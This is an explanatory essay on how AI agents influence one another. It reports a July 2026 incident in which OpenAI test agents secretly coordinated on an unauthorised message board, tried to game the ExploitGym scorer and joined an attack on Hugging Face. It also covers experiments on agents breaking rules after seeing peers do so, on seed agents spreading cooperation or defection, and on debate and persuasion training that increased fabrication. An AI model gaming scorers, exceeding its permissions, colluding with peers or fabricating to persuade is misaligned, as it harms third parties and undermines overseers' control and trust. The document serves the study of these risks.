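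The research forum could provide a better test of whether agents are inclined to persuade their peers. Honest colleagues rarely changed the target's direction, but they had no particular reason to change it. Researchers could give one agent an ordinary incentive, such as credit when others adopt its approach, and see whether it starts to steer its colleague without a hidden instruction.

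## Peer influence among OpenAI's agents in July 2026, and an experiment modelled on it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing influenced one another without any researcher telling them to. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but many of them found a shared message board and joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is based on the board's contents and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the reasoning that agents wrote before acting. About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, posting over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents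 took part in the attack.

### Who joined, and when

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a program using one specified flaw. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents assigned one of these programs had no honest way to pass, and many looked for a way to trick the automated scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

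On 11 July, one agent announced a breakthrough in the attack. A second agent repeated the announcement and posted its own version, and hundreds of agents then left other projects to join. Participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90%. The higher figure covers 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, though some of them may have taken part only briefly. Agents that arrived during the attack also joined quickly, despite having spent little time with the group.

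The 90% describes a selected group of agents, so it doesn't estimate how often an agent will join its peers in breaking a rule. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never used the board. Those that did usually had an impossible task and had already looked for a way to cheat. By the time the attack began, the 533 had spent hours reading and posting messages, mostly about cheating. A group selected in this way would probably join at a high rate even if its members had little influence on one another's willingness to break rules.

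The agents did influence what their peers worked on. One agent, which had been organising a different project, read about the breakthrough and judged it more important than its own work, so it posted an alert and set up a place on the board to organise the attack. The news changed its view of what was worth doing without another agent having to argue with it. This counts as persuasion under Smith and colleagues' definition, since supplying information is enough.

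Switching after a second agent had reproduced the result was also a sensible response to evidence, whatever one thinks of the goal, because a reproduced result is stronger evidence than a repeated opinion. The agents didn't always make this distinction. When the agent that posted the board's first message received replies, it concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same moment. The replies were not independent discoveries, because its own message had inspired them.

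### A false belief that the group kept

The agents' largest shared mistake was believing that the scorer would also check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not found its answer in the intended way. They came to believe this from reading the paper that describes ExploitGym, but OpenAI's version did not include such a check. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers the scorer expected, so any of them could have passed by submitting the answer.

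Agents passed the belief to one another as established fact. About ten hours after an agent posted the board's first message, a newcomer with the same task and a much larger remaining budget messaged that agent. The older agent gave the newcomer its notes and told it that the group had the answers but couldn't use them, because the scorer was strict about how an agent had obtained them. The scorer had no such check, but the newcomer then directed hundreds of agents in projects to get around it.

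This resembles the failures in honest debates, where agents that share a model also share its errors. Here the agents had also read the same paper, so their agreement about the scorer was little better evidence than one agent's reading. Some of the influence was well meant. Agents sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the answer to their own task, because they thought just seeing it would disqualify the newcomers.

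### Assignments from a peer

The newcomer with the large budget became one of the group's main coordinators. It had no formal authority over the others, but it sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 20% of all assignments on the board on 9 July and about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators had become more active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Because the sample is small, the true share could be between about 17% and 48%.

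The coordinator seems to have owed its position more to its resources than to eloquence. The older agent reasoned that the newcomer could take over the research because it had budget left, which is a good reason to defer. Many agents also had a practical reason to accept direction, because they were duplicating one another's work. They developed shared signals for claiming equipment, asking others to wait and vetoing a step, but they still sometimes came into conflict.

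Early on 12 July, all eleven of the agents that an AI analysis ranked as the attack's most important coordinators stopped running, and activity fell sharply. But a large share of the other agents stopped at the same time, probably because an outside process ended their runs, and the attack had produced nothing useful about the scorer. The fall in activity therefore can't show how much the remaining agents relied on the coordinators to tell them what to do.

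Peers' approval could also make a harmful act look acceptable. One agent took a malicious and deceptive step in the attack after other agents on the board had approved it. An AI model that later reviewed the transcript for the investigators suggested that this approval made the step less concerning. The other agents had no right to authorise anything, so their approval shouldn't have swayed the agent or the reviewer.

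### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some of the group's experiments could ruin the task of the agent that ran them. For example, an agent might have to disable the program it was supposed to break into, with no way to restore it if the experiment failed. Some agents volunteered. In other cases, the coordinator appointed a long-running agent as a recruiter, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to take the risk.

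Recruiters sometimes pressed hard. One told its target that there was "NO scoring value loss" because the target had already seen its answer and was, in the group's view, disqualified. It added that the experiment "saves hundreds" and ended with "please honor commit", apparently a reference to an earlier promise. The message combined a claim that the target had nothing to lose with appeals to the good of others and to consistency. Several agents that ran such experiments crashed or ended their own runs, while the group gained information.

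These cases are the best evidence of persuasion in the incident, because the agents gave up something for a benefit that went mostly to others. The sacrifice was smaller than it looks, since the recruiters chose agents that had little budget left, and at least some of these believed they had already failed. The argument would have been good if that belief had been true, but it was false, so an agent could throw away a task it might still have passed. Nothing suggests that the recruiter knew the belief was false, so the message was a mistaken argument and not a deception.

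Other agents recognised that the group was doing something wrong and continued anyway. OpenAI later published part of one agent's reasoning, which is quoted in *Peer pressure works on AI agents* (Laurmaa, 2026). The agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope of its work but gave two reasons to continue, only the second of which concerned other agents: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." According to Wijk and colleagues, agents generally knew that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they expected the group's research to be broadly useful and were inclined to help their peers.

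### Persuasion, a shared incentive or copies of one model

At least four explanations could account for such wide participation, and they are not exclusive.

Persuasion is one possible explanation for the agents' behaviour. The agents read messages, changed their plans and sometimes took risks they would otherwise have had no reason to take. Communication was necessary, because no agent could have joined an attack it hadn't heard of. But that doesn't show that the messages made agents more willing to break rules, since agents that were already willing may only have learned of an opportunity.

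A shared incentive would explain much of this willingness. Unlike the scheduling assistants in the study by Smith and colleagues, most of the agents on the board shared the goal of finding a general way to fool the scorer, and any of them could use what another discovered. An agent in this position may follow its peers' suggestions without trusting them much, because it would have done the same with the same information.

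The incentive is hard to separate from the persuasion, though, because the agents learned from one another what would serve their interests. An agent with an impossible task has an obvious reason to attack a company that hosts datasets only if it believes the attack might reveal how the scorer works, and most agents got that idea from the board.

Another possible reason the agents behaved alike is that most were copies of the same model. About 95% of those involved in the attack ran on a single internal OpenAI research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of one model with similar tasks will often reach the same decision. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents seemed to understand messages that contained too little context to make sense on their own. They suggest that the agents may have shared that context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

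The final share of copies that joined the attack is not enough to establish peer influence. If each copy had a 90% chance of joining once it knew that the attack was promising, whatever the others did, about 90% would join without any of them conforming. The same share could join if each copy was reluctant at first but gave way as it saw more peers taking part. The timing isn't enough either, because the breakthrough made the attack more promising just as the number of participants began to grow.

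A fourth explanation is training. One researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, so they may have treated requests on the board as instructions. If so, they were applying a learned habit in the wrong place, and a well-argued message might have had no more effect than a plain order. Several researchers also told the investigators that these models had tended to set up and use unauthorised message boards since at least May 2026, which suggests that they were already inclined to consult one another before the July test. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

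One way to separate these explanations would be to restart an agent just before its decision and change what it had read. In one version, it would learn about the breakthrough from a peer, and in another, it would find the same facts in a document with no sign that other agents were involved. If it joined equally often in both, the presence of peers would matter little. Wijk and colleagues could not run this test on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access after the incident.

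The investigators may also have had an inaccurate picture of what happened. The transcripts were too long to read in full, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. They found that Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they worry that its summaries were too charitable or made the agents look better coordinated than they were. Sol was apparently swayed just by reading the agents' reasoning, though it wasn't a member of the group and they had written nothing to persuade it.

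On balance, there is strong evidence that agents influenced one another by telling each other what was possible, what was worth working on and who should do it. There is much less evidence that they weakened one another's respect for rules, since most had started looking for a way to cheat before they met.

### Check Point's experiment

The security company Check Point Software Technologies designed an experiment that isolates some of the factors that were mixed together in the incident. Laurmaa, one of its research engineers, describes it in the article quoted above. Check Point sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in showing that AI agents can be led astray, but the most obvious form of pressure backfired in its experiment.

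The company placed one agent in an imaginary finance team. The agent had to finish a report, but the file it needed was in a folder it had instructions not to open. To obey, it had to say it was blocked and ask for help. Before each step, it read a shared board with updates from ten teammates. The researchers had written all the teammates' messages in advance, which let them repeat each condition hundreds of times and change one thing at a time.

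As in the July incident, the agent had a task it couldn't complete within the rules and a channel on which other agents posted. Opening the forbidden folder counted as a violation. The researchers aimed to adjust the scenario so that the agent would break the rule in roughly half of the runs without further pressure. The actual baseline was 33% in one series of tests and 44% in another, so each result below is given with the baseline from its own series.

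| What the teammates did | Violations at baseline | Violations in this condition |
|---|---|---|
| Insisted that the restriction no longer applied | 33% | 11% |
| Argued that the benefits outweighed the cost | 33% | 9% |
| Asked the agent to return a favour | 33% | 17% |
| One teammate went back on its promise to comply | 33% | 48% |
| Eight teammates went back on their promises | 44% | 98% |

In the second condition, the teammates compared the harm of leaving three work tickets blocked with the harm of briefly opening a folder. In the third, the request came from a teammate that had helped the agent earlier. All three approaches made violations less common. When a teammate told the agent that it was choosing the worse option, the agent answered that the rule was "categorical" and not a matter of weighing pros and cons.

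In one of the runs where teammates reversed themselves, a teammate announced at the start that it agreed with the rule and would not open the folder, and six others replied that they would comply too. In the next update, they reported that they had reconsidered and opened the file. They gave no reasons and didn't ask the agent to do the same, but it opened the folder on its next turn.

A single reversal raised violations by 15 percentage points. With 200 runs in each condition, a difference of that size would be about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

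### Why example beat argument

One plausible reason is that an argument for breaking a rule draws the agent's attention to the rule. The agent has to answer the argument, and it restates its commitment to the rule when it does. Developers also train models to resist people who try to talk them out of their instructions, and a teammate who insists that a restriction no longer applies sounds much like such a person. A teammate who only reports what it did makes no request for the agent to refuse.

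The agent may also have learned from the reversals that the folder would open, that several colleagues in the same position had found no better solution, and perhaps that nobody had stopped them. A human employee might likewise infer from this how seriously the company takes its rule. That wouldn't make opening the folder right, but it would mean the agent wasn't blindly imitating the others when it changed course.

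However, "example against argument" is a slightly misleading name for the contrast. The teammates who insisted that the restriction was gone also claimed that several of them had already read the file, so the agent heard about an example there too, yet it broke the rule in only 11% of runs. In both conditions, the agent had only text on a board to go on. The conditions differed in that the insistent teammates wanted something from the agent, whereas the others first promised to obey and then changed course without asking for anything. Testing how much the broken promises matter would require teammates who had opened the folder from the start and never promised anything.

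The reviews in the study by Smith and colleagues showed that arguments do not always backfire. The influencers in that study could read and answer the target's objections. Check Point's teammates followed a script, so their arguments couldn't improve. A persuader that could respond might have done better than 17%.

The size of these effects also depends on the starting point, since an undecided agent is easier to sway than one that nearly always obeys. Researchers often compare effects across different baselines using odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. One reversal multiplied the odds of a violation by about 1.9, and eight multiplied them by about 62. If the same multiples applied to an agent that breaks the rule in 1% of runs, one reversal would raise the rate to only about 2%, but eight would raise it to about 39%. Nobody knows whether the multiples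 would carry over, since a firmer commitment might also be harder to change. The calculation does suggest that a group of peers could strongly influence a reliable agent even if a single peer had little effect.

### Influence that leaves no trace in the reasons

Check Point also examined whether the agent's logs showed its teammates' influence. In more than 400 violations, the agent never cited a teammate as a reason.

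A log of the agent's reasons can leave out a major cause of its violations. If the agent breaks the rule in 44% of runs with no reversals by teammates and in 98% of runs with eight, then at least 54 of every 98 violations in the second condition, more than half, would not have occurred without the reversals. A supervisor who read only the agent's reasons would not have attributed any of the violations to the teammates.

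The agent wasn't necessarily hiding its teammates' influence when it didn't mention it. It may have seen the need for the file as its reason, and its teammates' example may only have made that reason seem strong enough to act on. People often explain their choices this way too. Batra and colleagues found in debates that an agent's written reasons can be a poor record of what influenced it.

OpenAI's agents were sometimes more forthcoming about peer influence. The one quoted above gave "peers doing it" as a reason. A mention of peers is useful evidence, but an investigator can infer very little from its absence.

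*Frontier models cave to peer pressure*, a forum post about an experiment from Waterloo, describes a different mismatch. The researchers gave models problems with checkable answers and told them that other named AI models had already agreed on an answer, which was in fact wrong. Those other models existed only as a line in the prompt. According to the post, two of these imaginary peers were enough to make the models submit the wrong answer after working out the right one in their private notes. If that account is accurate, a supervisor who could read the notes would at least see that the model had found the right answer, whereas Check Point's agent left no comparable clue to its teammates' role.

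Investigators can't tell the difference from a single transcript, so they need to run the agent again with its peers' messages removed or altered.

### Scripted teammates and a single model

Scripting the teammates makes the cause of the agent's behaviour clear, but it also means the agent can't influence them. In a real team, an agent that refuses and explains why might stop the first colleague from changing its mind, or persuade it to change back. Each new violation might also encourage the next, so that one reversal leads to eight. Laboratory populations of agents choosing between two options can shift in this way, but those choices break no rules. The experiment measures how strongly an agent responds to eight reversals, but not how often eight unscripted colleagues would reverse themselves.

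The board also differed from the one in July. Check Point's teammates first declared that they would obey, and the agent could follow its rule by asking for help. Many of OpenAI's agents joined a board on which cheating was already the main topic, so there was no norm of compliance for them to see break down. The experiment supports the idea that peers' conduct can weaken an agent's respect for a rule, but it doesn't show how much that happened in July.

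A larger limitation is that Check Point tested only one model, which Laurmaa describes as a leading frontier model. Results from other models suggest that the choice of model matters a great deal. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #4* (2026) reports on a study in which Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School ran 17 experiments with six advanced models. Coding agents had to pass a defective automated test. They were instructed not to get around it, and could report the problem instead.

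In one of these experiments, 94% of agents broke the rules after seeing another agent's shortcut accepted, compared with 4% of those whose shared records contained only legitimate work. But Claude Opus 5.5 pointed out the defective test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted shortcut. If Check Point had chosen a model that behaves like this, it might have found almost no effect.

Unlike Check Point's agents, Vaid's agents saw that the grading system had accepted the shortcut. This apparent approval mattered, and it is a stronger signal than a colleague's word because it suggests that breaking the rule works. But it did not explain all the rule-breaking. In a separate experiment, 59 of 172 agents (34%) broke the rules even though an AI reviewer rejected almost every improper solution. A colleague's shortcut may also teach an agent a method it would not have thought of, so part of the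 gap between 94% and 4% could reflect knowledge rather than a change in willingness.

Vaid also tested larger networks, in which the agents could influence one another in turn. After he planted a single violation in networks of 256 agents, rule-breaking rose from 11% to 30% over successive rounds. This was still far below the near-universal participation on OpenAI's board, where the agents shared a goal and many had no honest way to reach it. Warnings from agents that kept to the rules limited how far the violations spread.

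## Persuasion used to spread cooperation and correct answers

Peers can also discourage bad conduct, as the warnings in Vaid's networks did. A developer might strengthen this effect by training an agent to persuade others to behave well. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this idea by training *seed agents* to argue for cooperation and then placing them among unmodified agents.

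### A game that rewards betrayal

The agents played the Red-Black Game, in which two teams of five choose to cooperate or defect in each of ten rounds. The table gives the points for an ordinary round.

| | Team B cooperates | Team B defects |
|---|---|---|
| Team A cooperates | A +3, B +3 | A −6, B +6 |
| Team A defects | A +6, B −6 | A −3, B −3 |

Whatever Team B does, Team A earns three points more by defecting: 6 instead of 3 if B cooperates, and −3 instead of −6 if B defects. The same is true for Team B. But if both teams follow this reasoning, each loses 3 points in a round instead of gaining 3. Three rounds count three, five and ten times as much as the others, so a game is worth 25 ordinary rounds. Two teams that always cooperate finish with 75 points each, and two that always defect finish with −75 each.

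In every round, the members of a team take turns recommending a move and giving reasons, then decide by majority vote. Most versions of the game use a story, for example about whether a country should join a vaccine-sharing programme or keep its supplies.

### Preparing the seeds and measuring their effect

Hsing and colleagues had a stronger model, Kimi-K2, write what an ideal cooperator would say to its teammates. It had to respond to earlier speakers, argue from the welfare of both teams, keep cooperating even after the other team exploited it, and persuade rather than threaten. They filtered out examples that argued for retaliation and fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-14B, on the rest. The examples came from 10,000 simulated games in five stories. They used three other versions of the game as tests.

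On these tests, teams of unmodified Qwen3-14B agents cooperated in 24.8% of rounds. Replacing one agent with a seed raised this to 62.2%, and a team of only seeds cooperated in 95.6%. This effect may not require training, since Gemini 3.1 Pro raised cooperation more than the seed did when its prompt asked it to cooperate. With only the standard prompt, it raised cooperation less than the seed did.

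A seed also casts one of the five votes, so Hsing and colleagues tested whether its arguments had an effect beyond that vote. In one test, they let the seeds state only how they would vote. In another, they replaced the seeds with copies of the model fine-tuned with the same method and settings, but on about 10,600 general reasoning examples.

| Seeds in the team | Seeds argue | Seeds only state their vote | Copies trained on general reasoning |
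|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 62% | 38% | 41% |
| 2 | 82% | 44% | 35% |
| 3 | 89% | 50% | 30% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% | 29% |

The last column suggests that the content of the training matters, although a single copy with no training in cooperation still raised the rate by 16 points.

Hsing and colleagues conclude from the muted seeds that persuasion drives the effect, but the figures are odd. Three or four seeds form a majority of the team, so if they vote to cooperate, the team should cooperate every time, not half the time. The figures would make sense if they averaged the seeded team with an opponent that always defected, since that average can't exceed 50%. The seeded teams would then have cooperated in 76–100% of rounds, at least as often as when the seeds could argue. The two teams' combined scores roughly fit this reading, and if it is right, the test doesn't show that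 arguments mattered.

Larger teams provide better evidence that seeds change their teammates' votes. In teams of 15, one seed raised cooperation from 52% to 100% in a story about a trade war and from 60% to 98% in one about sharing computer chips, far more than its own vote could add. In teams of five, one seed raised cooperation in the trade war only from 32% to 36%. The Friedkin-Johnsen model has the opposite pattern, with a lone fixed agent having less influence in a larger group. The researchers suggest that every teammate hears the seed and that those it convinces repeat its case to the others. They ran each condition only five times.

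The seeds spread unconditional cooperation. According to the paper, the main experiments used an opponent that always defects. Against it, a team that always cooperates finishes with −150 points, while one that always defects finishes with −75. Cooperating raises the two teams' combined score from −150 to 0, but the opponent gets all of the benefit. A principal whose agents face an exploiter might not want this kind of cooperation. In the version without a story, the instructions set the goal of "MAXIMUM TOTAL POINTS" without specifying whose points count. Some of the seed's success there may have come from resolving that ambiguity by counting both teams' points.

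### After the seeds leave, and in other games

Once teams were cooperating steadily, Hsing and colleagues replaced the seeds with unmodified agents. Cooperation fell from 93% to 64% in teams that had had one seed, and from 100% to 83% in teams that had had three. It lasted best in stories about a pandemic and AI safety, perhaps because these gave the remaining agents reasons they could repeat. But the agents could still see the results of earlier rounds, so they may only have been continuing a pattern. The researchers point out that a better test would have the same agents start a new game.

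The seeds also worked with other models. One Qwen seed raised cooperation among Llama 3.1 8B agents from 62–70% to 90–94%, depending on the story. Mistral Small 3.1 agents were harder to influence, with increases of 10 to 43 points. In a different game, where players choose how much to contribute to a common fund, unmodified agents' average contribution rose from 58.5 with no seeds to 65.8 with one and 73.4 with four.

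The transfer test emphasised in the paper's abstract is weaker evidence of influence. In *Sugarscape*, 100 agents on a grid need both sugar and spice to survive, and most have to trade for one of them. Agents with the cooperative training completed 91.5% of their trades, compared with 21.6% for unmodified agents, although both groups had instructions to exploit others. But every agent in the successful population had the training, so the result shows that the training carried over to a new game, not that a few trained agents changed the others.

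In a separate Sugarscape test, the researchers mixed seeds with unmodified agents. Trades between unmodified agents succeeded 34.8% of the time without seeds, 34.5% when seeds made up a fifth of the population, and 38.2% when they made up half. Seeding half the population made a larger difference late in the game, when the success rate was 55.3%, compared with 17.9% without seeds. With a fifth, the late rate was only 9.7%. These agents meet in pairs, so a seed can't address everyone at once. By the time it reaches an agent, failed trades may already have made that agent distrustful.

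### Two persuaders and a judge

A group can also use persuasion to find correct answers by having two agents argue for opposite answers before a neutral judge. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this form of debate in 2018 to help people or weaker models supervise stronger ones. In the debates among equals described earlier, agents instead revise their own answers and vote.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported an influential early test of whether debate helps a judge reach correct answers. Two debaters read a science fiction story that the judge could not see, and each defended a different answer to a question about it for three rounds. They could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. For comparison, a single *consultant* argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, while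 the judge asked questions.

| Help for the judge | Model as judge | Person as judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One consultant | 54% | 78% |
| Two debaters | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues then made the speakers more persuasive. A model wrote up to 16 versions of an argument, and a second model picked the one most likely to convince a judge. Like the judge, the second model couldn't read the story and wasn't told which answer was correct. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate.

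The result for consultants follows from arithmetic. Suppose a consultant defends the right answer half the time, and convinces the judge in 80% of those cases and in 40% of the cases where it defends the wrong answer. The judge is then right 80% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second, or 70% overall. If practice raises the consultant's success rates to 95% and 85%, the judge's accuracy falls to (95 + 15) / 2 = 55%, and if the consultant always succeeds, it falls to 50%.

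In a debate, the judge can't side with both speakers, so equal gains in skill cancel out. Khan and colleagues measured skill with Elo ratings, which come from chess, and rated each model separately for defending right and wrong answers. When two copies of a model debate, the judge's accuracy is

P(judge is right) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−A/400))

where A is the model's rating when it defends the right answer minus its rating when it defends the wrong one. If A is 0, the judge is right half the time, however eloquent the debaters are. If A is 100, the judge is right 64% of the time, and if A is 200, 76%. Training both sides to persuade therefore helps only if the side with the right answer improves more. In these debates it did, since the advantage was larger for the more persuasive models.

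One likely reason is that a debater can expose a false claim by quoting the passage that contradicts it. Khan and colleagues warn that their results are limited to settings with verified evidence. Without it, a debater could invent a different story in which its answer was right, and the judge would have no way to tell.

The advantage may not depend entirely on quotations. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that, on subjective questions, models were most persuasive when they defended the position they believed. But this advantage comes from sincerity, so a model with a mistaken belief would have it too.

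### Training the debaters

Khan and colleagues selected persuasive arguments but didn't train the debaters to produce them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind did train the debaters. One model learned both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, and a weaker model judged them. If six of the judge's eight verdicts accepted a solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

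When the researchers trained a solver without a critic, it learned to convince the judge of wrong answers, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came from an answer key. Slower training may explain some of the stability, because the runs with a critic used smaller learning steps and spent only half of each batch on solving problems.

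The critic could also mislead the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that padding alone made a message more persuasive. A limit of up to 150 words kept the game balanced but prevented critics from explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge.

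Whether a critic helps also depends on the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) paired strong debaters with weaker judges on programming problems and visual puzzles. In three of five pairings, a critic made the judge better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection without testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

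Results with other judges are mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific topics without verified quotations. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, but did not improve with a single consultant. With roughly 100 people in each condition, 57.6% is barely distinguishable from guessing between two answers. Among model judges with no assigned beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop may be due to chance.

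Weak judges may also do better when their advisers don't compete. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers worked through their disagreement together instead of arguing against each other. This improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average, but made stronger judges' results about 3–4% worse.

### Training one persuader without an opponent

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, studied how training a model only to persuade affects its honesty. They used records of criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A small model, Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, played the prosecutor, with a fixed list of evidence and no defence to oppose it. A larger model played the juror and stated the probability of guilt after each of three speeches.

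The prosecutor's reward was the increase in the juror's belief in guilt, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Before training, the two prosecutors raised a sceptical juror's belief from 0.10 to about 0.59 and 0.47. After 100 training steps, both raised it to about 0.96 on average. When a juror is almost always convinced, its belief provides little information about who is guilty. The same problem arises with a consultant that always succeeds.

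The prosecutors also became less honest. Against the sceptical juror, they made about one fabricated claim per trial before training and more than six afterwards. In a case about a sailor's stolen bag, Qwen3-4B cited a handwritten note and a "public-house surveillance video". Neither was in the evidence, and no such video could have existed at the time. The trained models also fabricated more when they played a house seller and a nutritionist, roles they had not practised.

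Wei and colleagues measured these changes using a list of 42 persuasion strategies. They classified 31 as acceptable and 11 as misaligned because those 11 distort the facts or put improper pressure on the listener.

| Category | Strategies |
|---|---|
| Acceptable (31) | Include evidence, logic, expert opinion, storytelling, compliments, appeals to fear and time pressure |
| Distortive (4) | False information, misrepresentation, false promises, rumors |
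| Coercive (7) | Dictating the listener's belief, social punishment, impersonating an authority, creating dependency, misstating the rules of the decision, discouragement, threats |

Avoiding all 11 misaligned strategies doesn't guarantee a sound argument, because the acceptable strategies include playing on the listener's existing beliefs and using subtle cues the listener doesn't notice. "Coercive" is broader here than in Smith and colleagues' study, because it covers a prosecutor that simply tells the juror to be 90% sure.

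Misrepresentation, false information and telling the juror what to believe were among the strategies most strongly associated with convincing the juror. Some acceptable strategies, such as logical argument, were also associated with success. The reward didn't depend on which kind of strategy was used, so it created no incentive to argue honestly.

The prosecutors may not have been lying on purpose. When the researchers asked them whether a fabricated claim was a true fact about the case, they sometimes said yes, and more often after persuasion training. They learned to recognise fabrications almost perfectly when taught to, but still used misaligned strategies about as often as before.

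### Correcting the persuader and what it costs

Telling the models which strategies to avoid, or first training them on honest speeches, reduced misconduct at the start. The effect faded once they trained for persuasion again. A penalty in the reward lasted better:

reward = increase in the juror's belief − 0.3 × number of misaligned strategies used

Leaving out the small formatting bonus, the penalty now makes a lie that raises the juror's belief by 0.2 reduce the total reward, but one that raises it by 0.4 still increases it. The penalty also counts each strategy only once per trial, so further fabrications after the first add no penalty. This may partly explain why the penalty reduced coercive strategies more than distortive ones.

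After 200 steps with the penalty and instructions about the strategies, the models used about 55% fewer misaligned strategies. But their effect on the juror's belief grew by only 26–27%, compared with about 75% for the smaller model and 130% for the larger after training on persuasion alone. The best compromise combined the penalty with early training on honest speeches by GPT-5.4-mini. It reduced misaligned strategies by 72% in the smaller model and 61% in the larger, and increased their effect on belief by 31% and 49%.

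The correction requires a full list of the evidence and another model to check every speech against it. That is feasible for a recorded trial, but a colleague's unpublished test results or another principal's calendar would be much harder to check. The study also used small models and simulated jurors, so the size of the trade-off may differ elsewhere.

### Seeds that spread defection

Developers can use the same method to spread defection. Hsing and colleagues trained a seed to argue for defection and placed it among Llama 3.1 8B agents, whose cooperation fell from 62% to 13%. A cooperative Llama seed had raised it from about 63% to 97%. The drop is larger in percentage points, but cooperation could rise by at most 38 points, so the figures don't show which seed was more persuasive.

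Hsing and colleagues acknowledge that malicious actors could use their method. They also warn that spreading cooperation is harmful if the agents are cooperating on something harmful, as OpenAI's agents did in July. They argue for seeds because nobody can retrain every agent in an open network, so influencing the others through conversation may be the only option, though an attacker in the same network could do this too.

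Persuasion does more good than harm only if the truth or the cooperative choice is easier to argue for than its opposite, or if someone constrains the persuader. In Khan and colleagues' debates, verified quotations gave the truth that advantage. A seed's argument for cooperation has no comparable support, because its teammates can't check whether the other team will cooperate in the next round. The word limit and the penalty for misaligned strategies are constraints, and both work only where someone controls the training.

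Hsing and colleagues tested cooperative and defecting seeds separately. Putting one of each in the same team would show whether cooperation has an advantage when both sides can argue for their choice.

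## Teaching agents when to yield and when to hold

A developer who can't control what other agents write may still be able to change how their own agent responds. But making the agent harder to persuade can prevent helpful changes of answer as well as harmful ones.

### Measuring both kinds of flip

Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, measure the two separately. *Resistance*, R, is the share of an agent's correct answers that are still correct after it reads its peers. *Utility*, U, is the share of its wrong answers that become correct. If the agent alone is right on a share p of the questions, then

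accuracy after reading peers = p × R + (1 − p) × U

Suppose an agent is right on 60 of 100 questions. After hearing from its peers, it keeps 90% of its correct answers (its resistance) and corrects 30% of its wrong ones (its utility). It keeps 54 correct answers and gains 12, for a total of 66. If training makes it ignore its peers, resistance rises to 100% but utility falls to 0%, and it ends with 60. For this agent, each percentage point of resistance adds 0.6 points of accuracy, and each point of utility adds 0.4. For an agent that is right 90% of the time, the values are 0.9 and 0.1, so stronger agents can lose more from harmful flips and gain less from helpful ones.

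### Training on both kinds of persuasion

In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) made an early attempt to train models both when to yield and when to hold. They had models discuss questions with known answers, then expanded each discussion into a tree whose branches follow different replies an agent could give at the same point. They scored each reply by whether it and the replies that followed from it were correct. They then paired better and worse replies from the same point and used *preference optimisation* to make the model more likely to give the better one.

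For example, suppose one agent says the capital of Australia is Sydney and another says Canberra. In one branch, the first agent accepts the correction, and both end up right. In another, the first agent insists on Sydney until the second gives in, and both end up wrong. From this tree, the first agent can learn to accept persuasion and the second can learn to resist it.

Training models only to resist persuasion made them worse at accepting good corrections, and vice versa. When every example rewards resistance, the better reply always keeps the original answer, so a model can learn to repeat itself without considering the argument. Training only on examples of acceptance rewards changing the answer every time. When the training includes both, neither habit works, and the model has to use the discussion to tell good corrections from bad ones.

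The combined training gave the best results on a mixture of good and bad persuasion. It also made models more resistant to misinformation and to being challenged without a reason. Discussions between models with 7–8 billion parameters were good enough to train one with 70 billion.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also paired stronger models with weaker ones. Before the training, a team's accuracy was close to that of its stronger member or its weaker one, depending on which answered first. After the training, the order mattered less, and the stronger model consistently improved the weaker one's performance. A group needs this because a developer usually doesn't know in advance which agent will be right.

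### Whether balanced training holds up

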